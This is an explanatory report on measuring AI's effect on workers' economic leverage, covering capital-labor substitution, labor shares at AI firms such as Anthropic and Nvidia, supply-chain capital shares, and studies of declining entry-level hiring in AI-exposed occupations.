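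Interest rates also make it harder to tell when AI began to affect occupations. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fits the rise in interest rates better. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) responds that the gap between exposed young workers and others kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Interest rates alone also wouldn't explain why the declines occurred mainly where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

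Comparisons like these will become harder as AI spreads. In 2022, researchers could compare industries that used AI with many that hardly did. If nearly every industry adopts it, no unaffected group will be left.

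## How easily can machines replace workers, and can that be measured?

Several explanations for the fall in the labor share depend on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, written σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more capital per worker, σ is 0.5. A higher σ means workers are easier to replace, so σ would be a natural indicator of human economic leverage if economists could agree on its value.

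### From σ to the labor share

Most estimates of σ start from the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = C × [α × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and C is overall productivity. The number α sets how much production relies on capital, and *Resolving the automation paradox* interprets it as capital's share of the tasks. When σ equals one, the function becomes Y = C × K^α × L^(1−α). This is called the Cobb-Douglas form, and many economic models use it because it is convenient.

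In competitive markets, firms add machines and workers until the last unit of each brings in just what it costs. If r is the yearly cost of a unit of capital and w is the wage, this implies

r/w = (α/(1−α)) × (K/L)^(−1/σ)

Multiplying both sides by K/L gives the ratio of capital income to labor income:

rK/wL = (α/(1−α)) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker raises the labor share. When σ is above one, the exponent is positive, so more capital per worker lowers the labor share.

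Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income and capital per worker then grows tenfold, with no change in technology. The ratio of capital income to labor income starts at two thirds. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of that and the labor share rises to 94 percent. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio more than triples and the labor share falls to 32 percent.

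| σ | Output per worker | Average pay | Labor share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as high | 2.4 times as high | 94% |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 60% |
| 1.25 | 2.9 times | 2.3 times | 49% |
| 2 | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 32% |

If the number of machines grows tenfold when σ is 0.5, firms soon run out of people to operate the extra machines. The income from each machine drops by 98 percent, so all the machines together earn less than the original ones did. When σ is 2, the same increase lowers the income from each machine by only 41 percent.

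Average pay rises in every row, even where the labor share falls by almost half. Pay rises because α stays the same, so the new machines do more of what machines already did. Machines that take over people's tasks raise α, which can lower pay.

### How much output depends on workers

The same function can estimate how much output an economy would lose if workers withdrew. The table below assumes an initial labor share of 60 percent and a fixed amount of capital.

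| Workers who leave | Output lost if σ = 0.5 | Output lost if σ = 1.25 | Output lost if σ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 percent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Half | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| 90 percent | 84% | 71% | 65% |
| All | 100% | 99% | 84% |

The first row equals the labor share multiplied by 1 percent. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, so losing 1 percent of workers reduces output by about 1 percent of the wage bill. The labor share therefore measures how much output a small withdrawal of workers would remove, whatever the value of σ. The loss from a large withdrawal also depends on σ, which determines how quickly the output lost per worker rises as more workers leave.

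When σ is above one, the fraction of output that would remain if all workers left equals the capital share raised to the power σ/(σ−1). With σ at 1.25, the tenfold increase in capital lowers the labor share from 60 to 49 percent, but the loss of output if all workers left falls only from 99 to 96 percent. With σ at 2, that loss falls from 84 to 54 percent. A decline in the labor share can therefore leave people's collective leverage nearly intact or remove much of it.

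These figures assume that workers have left permanently and firms have had time to reorganize. A sudden strike would usually reduce output more, because a machine designed for three operators can't immediately run with one. The last two rows also apply the function far outside anything economists have observed, since no modern economy has lost 90 percent of its workers. The estimate for half the workforce is less sensitive to σ, but few strikes involve close to that share of workers.

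### Why σ is hard to separate from technology

Economists can directly observe capital, wages, output and the labor share, but not which changes in technology favored machines over people. *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) proved that this makes it impossible to recover σ from one economy's history without further assumptions.

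Suppose that over several decades, an economy's capital per worker doubles, its output per worker grows by 50 percent, and its labor share falls from 60 to 56.6 percent. Each row below fits these facts as well as the wage and the return on capital.

| Assumed σ | Labor share if only capital had grown | Change in α needed to fit the data | Growth in C needed | Output lost if all workers left at the end |
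|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 75% | From 0.40 to 0.60 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | From 0.40 to 0.43 | 11% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 56.6% | None | 12% | 98% |
| 2 | 51.5% | From 0.40 to 0.35 | 14% | 81% |

If σ is 0.5, technology moved many tasks from people to machines, and the growth of capital hid part of the effect. If σ is 1.25, the growth of capital explains the entire fall in the labor share. If σ is 2, technology favored workers. More years of data don't help by themselves, because technology could have changed in a different way every year.

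One way around the problem is to assume that technology follows a simple path, such as steady growth in the productivity of machines and of workers. Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, tried a more flexible version of this approach on Canadian data for 1961 to 2012. They found several possible solutions and could not clearly separate σ from changes in technology. Earlier work with the same method had obtained clear answers for the United States and the euro area. Villacorta, in *Estimating Country Heterogeneity in Capital*, attributes the wide range of published estimates to different assumptions about technology.

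Economists can instead look for a change in wages or capital costs that has nothing to do with technology. Pleasant weather, for example, may make more people want to live in a town, which can lower wages there without changing the machines its factories could buy. Economists can then see whether those factories use less capital per worker than similar factories elsewhere.

### What the estimates show

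*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) used this approach for US manufacturing. It compared plants in areas with different wages, using local climate and shifts in demand from other industries to isolate wage differences that the plants' own technology had not caused. It estimated σ at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for a single plant.

The elasticity for all of manufacturing is higher because customers can switch between plants. When wages rise, a plant with few workers can raise its prices less than a plant with many, so it gains sales. In the simplest version of their model,

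σ for the sector = (1−χ) × σ within plants + χ × ε

ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices, and χ measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital. Suppose σ within plants is 0.4 and ε is 4. If half of all spending on capital and labor is at plants with a capital share of 30 percent and half is at plants with a share of 50 percent, χ is 0.04 and σ for the sector is 0.55. If the two shares are 20 and 60 percent, χ is 0.17 and σ for the sector is 1.0, even though no plant can replace its workers more easily than in the first case.

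With actual data, Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing, about a third of which came from production moving between plants. This largely answers Karabarbounis's objection that studies of individual firms miss such shifts, because the estimate stays below one even when they are included. However, the result covers only manufacturing, and σ could be higher in countries where plants differ more. An earlier draft of the paper, Oberfield and Raval (2014), estimated 0.81 for manufacturing in Chile, 0.84 in Colombia and 1.15 in India.

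The 2014 draft also objects that Karabarbounis and Neiman, whose comparison of countries gave an estimate of 1.25 for σ, did not control for technology that favors machines. If the countries where computer prices fell fastest also automated fastest for other reasons, the comparison would attribute the effects of that automation to cheaper computers and overestimate σ.

Most other research also points to a value of σ below one. Stewart and Li cite a 2008 survey in which the economist Robert Chirinko concluded that the evidence favored values of 0.40 to 0.60. Chirinko and colleagues later estimated σ at 0.40 from how firms' use of capital responds to its cost. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialized countries combined. The margin of error for the eleven-country estimate includes one, and both estimates depend on assumptions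 about technology because they come from national time series.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) conducted the largest review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, which covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9 when each study counted equally, which would make Cobb-Douglas a reasonable approximation. But they found that much of that figure came from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor certain results.

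A negative σ makes little sense, so a researcher who gets one has a good reason to try another method. But random errors also produce estimates that are much too high, and those look plausible. Suppose the true value is 0.3 and five studies find −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The five average to the true value, but if only the three positive results are published, their average is 0.6.

Gechert and colleagues found signs of publication bias. Positive estimates were about six times as likely to appear in print as negative ones. The data included 30 estimates just above the usual cutoff for statistical significance and only 9 just below it. Less precise studies also reported higher values, as one would expect if researchers kept looking until they found a significant result. Several methods of correcting for this bias reduced the average to about 0.5.

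Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that compared industries instead of countries and that used information on the cost of capital. That lowered the average to 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6. They acknowledge that choosing the best methods is subjective. Estimates from individual industries can also miss shifts in production between industries, so 0.3 may be too low for a whole economy. But even the average of 0.5 is well below the values at which cheaper capital alone could explain the fall in the labor share.

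### Whether the old estimates apply to AI

Almost all of this evidence concerns buildings, vehicles, factory equipment and computers far less capable than today's AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI's effects on developing economies, found no direct estimates for AI in Latin America, so it explored values from 0.8 to 1.6. Cheaper AI raises the labor share at the low end of that range and lowers it at the high end.

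*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) tries values from 1.5 to 10 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. In this model, better AI raises wages if σ is below one divided by the capital share, and lowers them if it is above. With a capital share of one third, the threshold is 3. The paper treats values that high as outside the range the evidence supports, but that evidence doesn't cover AI systems built since it was collected.

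In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), the economist Joel Prakken argues that AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for people in some occupations and will therefore raise σ above one. Because the price of using AI is falling quickly, he expects the labor share to fall too, and he calls such a decline the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. After removing taxes on production, he found no decline between ChatGPT's release and early 2026. The official series, which does not remove those taxes, has since set two more record lows.

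A falling labor share is a less certain marker of AI agent adoption than Prakken suggests, because the share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A stable share wouldn't rule out adoption either, because other forces could be pushing the share up.

A single σ also combines machines with very different effects on workers. *On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (Eden and Gaggl, 2017) separates information and communication technology from other capital. This technology's share of US income rose from 0.6 percent in 1950 to 4.1 percent in 2013, while the share going to other equipment had no clear trend. Between 1967 and 2013, the share of income from routine occupations, such as office support and factory work, fell from 37 to 21 percent, while the share from other occupations rose from 26 to 36 percent. Many workers thus lost ground much faster than the overall labor share suggests.

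*Robotic capital*, by Battisti, Del Gatto and colleagues, found a similar split for robots, which replaced skilled workers less readily than unskilled ones between 1995 and 2009. AI that can write software or analyze contracts could reverse that order, and an average from the robot era would then poorly predict who loses leverage next.

### Counting tasks instead

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model describes this kind of change more directly. It treats production as a list of tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. σ can stay well below one while machines learn to do more of the tasks.

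Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the model to AI research. If X is the amount of work that AI can supply, measured in worker equivalents, and α is the share of tasks AI can do, then

output = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds until α reaches X/(L+X). Beyond that point, AI can do more tasks than it has the capacity to cover, so people do some of those tasks as well. Output is then L+X, and a worker is worth the same as the amount of AI that can do one worker's work.

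The table applies this function to an invented economy where AI can supply nine times as much work as people do and σ is 0.5. Output and pay are relative to an economy with the same workers and no AI.

| Tasks AI can do | Output | Average pay | Labor share | Output lost if half of workers leave | Output lost if all leave |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 95% | 49% | 100% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% | 26% | 100% |
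| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 9% | 100% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 5% | 10% |

As AI's share of tasks rises from 40 to 80 percent, pay rises while labor's share of income collapses. Pay then falls back to where it would have been without AI. σ stays at 0.5 throughout, so even a perfect measurement of it would show no change.

The last two rows have the same output, pay and labor share. But if everyone stops working, production stops in the economy where people still do a tenth of the tasks, and falls by only 10 percent in the fully automated one. Neither the labor share nor σ would show that loss of leverage. This result depends on the remaining human tasks being indispensable, and firms would have every reason to change that if workers threatened to stop doing them.

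### Estimates for AI and AI research

AI companies might provide the best evidence on substitution, since they use large amounts of both computing power and skilled labor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compares research computing power per employee with the wage relative to the price of computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

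As computing became cheaper, the companies used far more of it per employee, which implies a σ of 2.58. But larger models require larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate based on the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, and σ came out at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate suggests that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power, and the second that they can't at all.

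The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Both estimates measure how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, not how easily AI can replace a researcher. Whitfill and Wu assume that a future AI could do the thinking as well as people. If it could, human researchers might lose much of their leverage even if σ were zero, because the companies would still need experiments but not people to design them.

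Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83, based on earlier models rather than new evidence about AI. The paper mainly asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Learning the exact value of σ would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about this, while learning how quickly AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45 percent.

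Some studies estimate replacement within a single task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) calculates how much labor an AI system can replace in sorting items into categories. With two categories, a small system replaces 80.4 percent of the labor and a medium-sized one 91.1 percent. With 500 categories, a 1 percent increase in model size raises the replacement rate by 0.28 percent at small scale but only 0.05 percent at medium scale. These rates describe what AI can do, not how firms respond to prices, so they are not values of σ. But they come closer to showing whether an employer still needs someone for a particular job.

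### σ as a warning sign

Estimates of σ rarely come early enough to serve as a warning. Oberfield and Raval's 2021 paper uses a census of factories that the US government conducts every five years, and its results stop in 2007. By the time a similar study covered the AI agents of 2026, firms might already have reorganized around them.

The direction of change is also uncertain. The 2014 draft found that σ in US manufacturing rose slightly between 1972 and 2007, from 0.67 to 0.73, while the published version found a slight decline over the same years. Ialenti and Pialli report a rise across countries in *The increase in the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour*. Feder (2026), in *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change*, lets σ vary and treats changes in substitution as a separate effect of technology in 32 OECD countries. If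 researchers can't agree on whether σ rose or fell over several decades, a small change from one year to the next would mean very little.

The value of σ still matters for interpreting other indicators, because the same fall in the labor share can justify different forecasts. Suppose the share falls by 5 points while companies invest heavily in AI. If σ is above one, further investment could keep lowering the share even if AI took over no more tasks. If σ is below one, the decline probably came from AI taking over tasks, and more investment without further automation would tend to raise the share again. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, also calls substitutability the key question for whether growth could accelerate sharply.

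Tracking the tasks themselves may give earlier information. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work in AI research, with a range of 30 to 73 percent depending on the paper's assumptions.

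At the central estimate, more than 90% of the remaining human-only work would disappear each year. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid staff growth at AI companies that the same paper reports, so METR's test tasks are probably easier to automate than the jobs they represent.

A record of real work would be more convincing. Tadepalli describes a 2026 study by Favaro and Wright that divides Anthropic's research and development into 378 categories, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each one. Favaro and Wright published only overall shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks still require people. If companies released the ratings for each category every few months, researchers could track the loss of human-only tasks without first estimating σ.

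## Do frontier firms and AI-exposed occupations need fewer people?

Payroll records and company accounts come out within weeks or months, much sooner than the factory censuses behind many estimates of σ. If AI is reducing the need for people, the companies and occupations closest to the technology are a natural place to look first.

Among frontier firms, AI developers and heavy users of AI need to be measured separately, because a developer can hire quickly while its products let its customers hire fewer people.

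### AI developers and their headcount

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its October filing for a public share offering (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its revenue in the first half of the year was about 14 times as high as a year earlier.

IBM, the leading computer company of 1985, had about 405,000 employees that year. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that AI developers use, had about 36,000 in January 2025.

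| Company | Employees | Revenue, yearly rate | Revenue per employee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM, 1985 | 405,000 | $50 billion | $123,000 |
| Nvidia, year to January 2025 | 36,000 | $130.5 billion | $3.6 million |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 5,300 | $32.6 billion | $6.2 million |

US consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so IBM's figure is about $370,000 in today's dollars. At that rate, Anthropic would need 88,000 people to earn its current revenue.

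The comparison exaggerates how little labor Anthropic's products require. IBM made much of its own hardware, and its own staff sold and repaired it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in six months (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Much of that money goes to companies whose employees design chips, build data centers and keep them running. Headcounts also leave out contractors, such as people an outside firm pays to rate a model's answers.

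Rapid growth also makes the ratio unstable. Anthropic's run rate, which projects a year's revenue from a recent shorter period, was $4 billion in July 2025. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected to pass $50 billion within about two months. Dividing $50 billion by 5,300 employees gives $9.4 million each, about 50% more than the figure in the table. The table also compares the company's revenue from January to June with its number of employees in September, when it probably had more staff.

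### What the developer itself adds

Value added per worker is a better measure because it leaves out what a company buys from others. Anthropic's value added can be roughly estimated from the costs Franzen reports for the first half of 2026.

| | Anthropic |
|---|---:|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 8.95 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 |
| Other costs except staff | About 1.7 |
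| **Value added** | **About 2.5** |
| Personnel | 3.15 |
| Operating loss | 0.69 |
| **Labor share** | **About 128%** |

This comes to about $930,000 of value added per employee at a yearly rate, compared with $6.2 million of revenue. Value added per worker averages roughly $200,000 across the US economy. By this measure, Anthropic's employees are between four and five times as productive as the average US worker, a much smaller gap than the one implied by revenue.

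The labor share exceeds 100 percent because Anthropic paid its staff more than it added in value, and investors covered the difference. The calculation would have been meaningless a year earlier because the company's value added was negative. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.33 billion on computing and had $1.16 billion of revenue.

The result also depends heavily on accounting choices. The estimate treats all computing as a running cost. If statisticians counted $4.5 billion of it as investment in new models, value added would rise to about $7 billion and the labor share would drop to 45 percent, even though the same people would be doing the same work. Gross value added would also include depreciation on equipment that Anthropic owns.

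Stock-based pay affects the labor share even more. Anthropic reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes stock-based pay and noncash charitable contributions. These two items therefore cost about $2.3 billion. If nearly all of this were stock-based pay and the personnel figure included it, cash pay would be only about $0.8 billion. Counting only cash pay would then give a labor share of 34 percent instead of 128 percent.

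Nvidia had similarly high revenue per employee, but its labor share was far lower. In the year to January 2025, it had an operating profit of $81.5 billion and spent $16.4 billion on research, sales and administration. Even if all that spending had been pay, its labor share, excluding wages in production costs, would have been only about 17 percent. Much of Nvidia's profit came from the high prices customers paid for scarce chips, so the low labor share doesn't show that Nvidia could have designed the chips without its engineers.

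### Following a dollar through the supply chain

A developer's own accounts don't show how much human work goes into its product, because much of that work happens at its suppliers. The **network-adjusted private capital share** covers the whole supply chain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines it as the part of a dollar spent on a good that ultimately pays for value added by capital rather than labor.

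A hypothetical company sells $100 of AI services. It pays its staff $20, spends $70 on a supplier and leaves the other $10 for its owners. In the first column below, the supplier is a highly automated data center. In the second, it is a firm whose employees check the AI's work by hand. Neither supplier buys anything from anyone else.

| Where the customer's $100 goes | Supplier is a data center | Supplier employs human checkers |
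|---|---:|---:|
| AI company's staff | $20 | $20 |
| AI company's owners | $10 | $10 |
| Supplier's staff | $14 | $60 |
| Supplier's owners | $56 | $10 |
| **AI company's own capital share** | **33%** | **33%** |
| **Network-adjusted capital share** | **66%** | **20%** |

The AI company's accounts are identical in both cases, but the people in its supply chain receive $34 in one and $80 in the other. The network-adjusted measure therefore distinguishes outsourcing from automation, which a single firm's labor share can't do.

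Real companies often buy from each other, so the calculation has to cover all of them at once:

capital's part of a dollar spent at a firm = the firm's own capital income per dollar of sales + the sum, over its suppliers, of (purchases per dollar of sales × capital's part of a dollar spent at that supplier)

Suppose the data center now spends $20 of every $100 it earns on the AI company's services, pays its staff $20 and leaves $60 for its owners. If D is capital's part of a dollar spent at the AI company and C is its part of a dollar spent at the data center, then

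D = 0.10 + 0.70 × C

C = 0.60 + 0.20 × D

Solving the two equations gives about 60 percent for the AI company and 72 percent for the data center. If neither paid anyone for work, both figures would be 100 percent. Machines would then produce the services and equipment needed for more machines, which the lab calls a full self-replication loop, and workers would have no labor left to withhold from that supply chain.

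There was no sign of movement in that direction by July 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the share for electronics manufacturing was flat or falling slightly, and that the highest share in any sector was below its peak earlier this century. Electronics is worth watching because AI depends on it, but a sector average could hide a few highly automated factories.

Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis are developing similar measures. Samuels and Senel (2026) trace labor and capital through US supply chains and find that producing investment goods relies heavily on workers without college degrees. An investment boom could therefore increase some workers' leverage even if the new equipment later replaces other people. But like the labor share, these measures track payments, not how hard each worker would be to replace.

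### Firms that adopt AI

Studies of firms that adopt AI usually compare them with similar firms that have not. If junior employment falls from 100 to 95 at adopters and rises from 100 to 103 at the other firms, the estimated effect is a loss of 8 jobs per 100. This estimate assumes that junior employment would have changed equally in both groups if neither had adopted AI.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used US résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that had adopted generative AI with other firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate generative AI into its work. Their data covered nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. In an early version of the study, junior employment at adopters had fallen by roughly 8 percent relative to other firms after six quarters, mostly because adopters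 hired fewer people.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a review of recent research, reports that the decline in the study was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and that adopters increasingly removed tasks AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs. Both findings suggest that AI contributed to the decline. Senior employment hardly changed.

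But many firms that advertise for AI specialists may be fast-growing technology companies that hired too many juniors during the pandemic and would have cut back anyway. The concentration in exposed occupations makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since software jobs are both highly exposed to AI and common at those companies.

A Danish study casts more doubt on the role of adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys about AI use with official employment records. The first version, from 2025, found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the 2026 version finds declining employment among young workers in exposed occupations, but the changes at individual firms are unrelated to whether the employer encourages AI use.

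The difference may arise because an employer's encouragement is a weaker sign of adoption than a decision to hire AI specialists. Employees often use chatbots without being asked, so firms that don't encourage AI may use it almost as much as those that do. Young people's job prospects may also have worsened for reasons that affected both kinds of firm.

Managers report that AI has had little effect on employment so far. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and more than 80 percent said AI had not changed their employment over the previous three years. On average, though, the firms expected AI to reduce it by 0.7 percent over the next three. Managers may not notice that they would have hired more people without AI, so the survey is stronger evidence against mass layoffs than against slower hiring.

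Other research suggests that the effect may be smaller or have another cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that juniors made up a declining share of hires in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work could explain the pattern. New employees are harder to train remotely, and many jobs that people can do from home are also ones that AI can help with. Johnston and Makridis used the same US employer data as in their labor share estimate and found that employment grew in industries more exposed to AI, though an industry can add jobs overall while its firms hire fewer juniors.

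### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on occupations comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six US workers, to track monthly employment in hundreds of occupations and several age groups.

They ranked occupations by AI exposure and compared more and less exposed workers of the same age within the same firm. If a firm stopped hiring because its sales had fallen, that should have affected both groups, so the comparison would not attribute the whole decline to AI.

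The first version of the study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Pay had changed much less than employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the pattern remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work or excluding the technology industry, and that it grew stronger in the nine months after the study came out.

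The lab and ADP launched a dashboard in June 2026 to track the pattern (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). It follows 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout the five years ending in April 2026. In November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, these firms employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations. The table shows average yearly growth since then and the total change this growth implies by April 2026.

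| Workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---:|---:|
| All ages, per year | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| All ages, total | +4% | +7% |
| Ages 22 to 25, per year | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25, total | −12% | +7% |

Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was about 18 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed ones. The dashboard shows weak signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell, while the number of young home health aides grew.

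Employment in this age group can fall without layoffs if firms hire too few young workers to replace those who turn 26. Workers who were 23 in November 2022, for example, had all left the group by April 2026. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees, 25 of whom leave the age group or the firm each year. If it hires 21 replacements instead of 25, its junior employment falls by 4 percent without any layoffs.

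Young workers in exposed occupations are a small group, which also helps explain why many national studies find no effect. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the dashboard's sample, or about 340,000 people. If 38 percent of them were in the most exposed occupations, as in the sample as a whole, a 12 percent fall would be about 16,000 jobs, or roughly a third of 1 percent of all jobs in the sample.

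The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. A follow-up study by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026) found none after accounting for other differences between occupations. These results are strong evidence against a large effect on all workers, but much weaker evidence against an effect on young workers in a few occupations, because the survey includes few of them each month.

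Tucker (2026) found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the decline may have begun earlier. Few firms could have reorganized their work around AI within weeks, so an immediate fall is a reason to suspect another cause. Higher interest rates are one possible cause of the early decline, though they explain less of the gap's later growth.

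The choice of firms could also exaggerate the decline. The dashboard leaves out firms that started, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years. If young programmers increasingly join start-ups, the dashboard would show fewer of them at older firms but leave out their new jobs. However, tracking the same firms throughout keeps measured employment from changing just because ADP gains or loses a customer.

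Exposure scores don't indicate whether an occupation will need fewer people, because they measure what AI can do and not how customers respond to lower prices. If AI halves the time it takes to write a program, firms need half as many programmers to produce the same amount of software. But if the lower price leads customers to order three times as much, firms need 50 percent more programmers than they did before AI, even though the exposure score is the same.

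Together, the studies provide stronger evidence of a decline in entry-level hiring than of a general loss of jobs. AI plausibly contributed to the decline because it is strongest where people delegate whole tasks to AI, but researchers have not yet shown how much of it AI caused.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the US job market, examined a much larger group in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report published with RAISE US. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million under the trend.

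White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate of missing white-collar jobs also includes 800,000 that were never added, which assumes that employment would otherwise have followed its old trend.

If white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points per year more slowly since 2019 than the trend assumes, even without AI, the trend would now predict about 450,000 fewer jobs, and the gap between predicted and actual employment would shrink by nearly a third. Employment has fallen since 2023 whichever trend is used, but the fall began soon after an unusual hiring boom. The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of that boom may explain part of the gap.

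Its figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy had hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally make up 20 percent of advertisements, a fall of this size would reduce their share to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. This modest change fits the report's conclusion that the missing workers were never hired.

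Software shows a sharper division between beginners and experienced workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, cites research by the Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit Girls Who Code, which found that job ads for entry-level software developers fell by 27 percent in four years while senior developers' pay jumped. Those four years began near the end of the hiring boom, so AI may not explain the whole fall. The rise in senior developers' pay suggests that employers still wanted software expertise.

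### Losing leverage before losing a job

Fewer job openings can weaken the bargaining power of workers who still have jobs. Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to three US presidents, argues that "tighter job markets give workers options," as Irwin and Brown report. Workers with several offers can demand better pay and conditions because their employer knows they might leave.

A simple bargaining model shows how this works. Suppose a worker and a firm evenly split the difference between the most the firm would pay and the least the worker would accept:

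pay = worker's fallback + ½ × (firm's maximum − worker's fallback)

The fallback is what the worker could expect to earn elsewhere. The firm's maximum is the lower of what the work is worth to it and what it would cost to have AI do the same work.

| | Firm's maximum | Worker's fallback | Pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Other firms hire fewer people | $100,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
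| AI can also do the job for $70,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |

The worker's pay falls by a quarter even though they keep the job and do it as well as before. In practice, wages adjust more slowly because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff. The loss might first appear as smaller raises, workers being less willing to complain, or fewer people quitting.

Current statistics are poorly suited to finding those signs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes quit rates by industry but not by occupation, so a fall among accountants might not show up in the figures for their industries. Quits also fall whenever the economy slows. It would be more useful to compare trends in quits and raises among workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations. Payroll records could make this possible, although they don't always show whether a person resigned or was dismissed.

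The two studies of exposed occupations that use recent wage data have conflicting results on whether exposure raises or lowers pay, and the original canaries study found little effect. Any weakening of workers' bargaining power has not yet produced a clear, general fall in wages.

Some experienced workers may gain leverage from the decline in junior hiring. A senior developer who can direct several AI agents may be worth more to an employer, and fewer beginners means fewer future competitors. But this advantage depends on the work continuing to require that developer's judgment. The decline also leaves firms dependent on a smaller group of people, and young workers who can't get a first job have no employer to bargain with.

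AI specialists are an extreme case. Anthropic's annualized personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were nearly $1.2 million per employee, probably including a large amount in shares. Nolan reports that the company also warns in its filing that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. The possibility that they will leave gives them some influence over Anthropic's behavior as well as their own pay.

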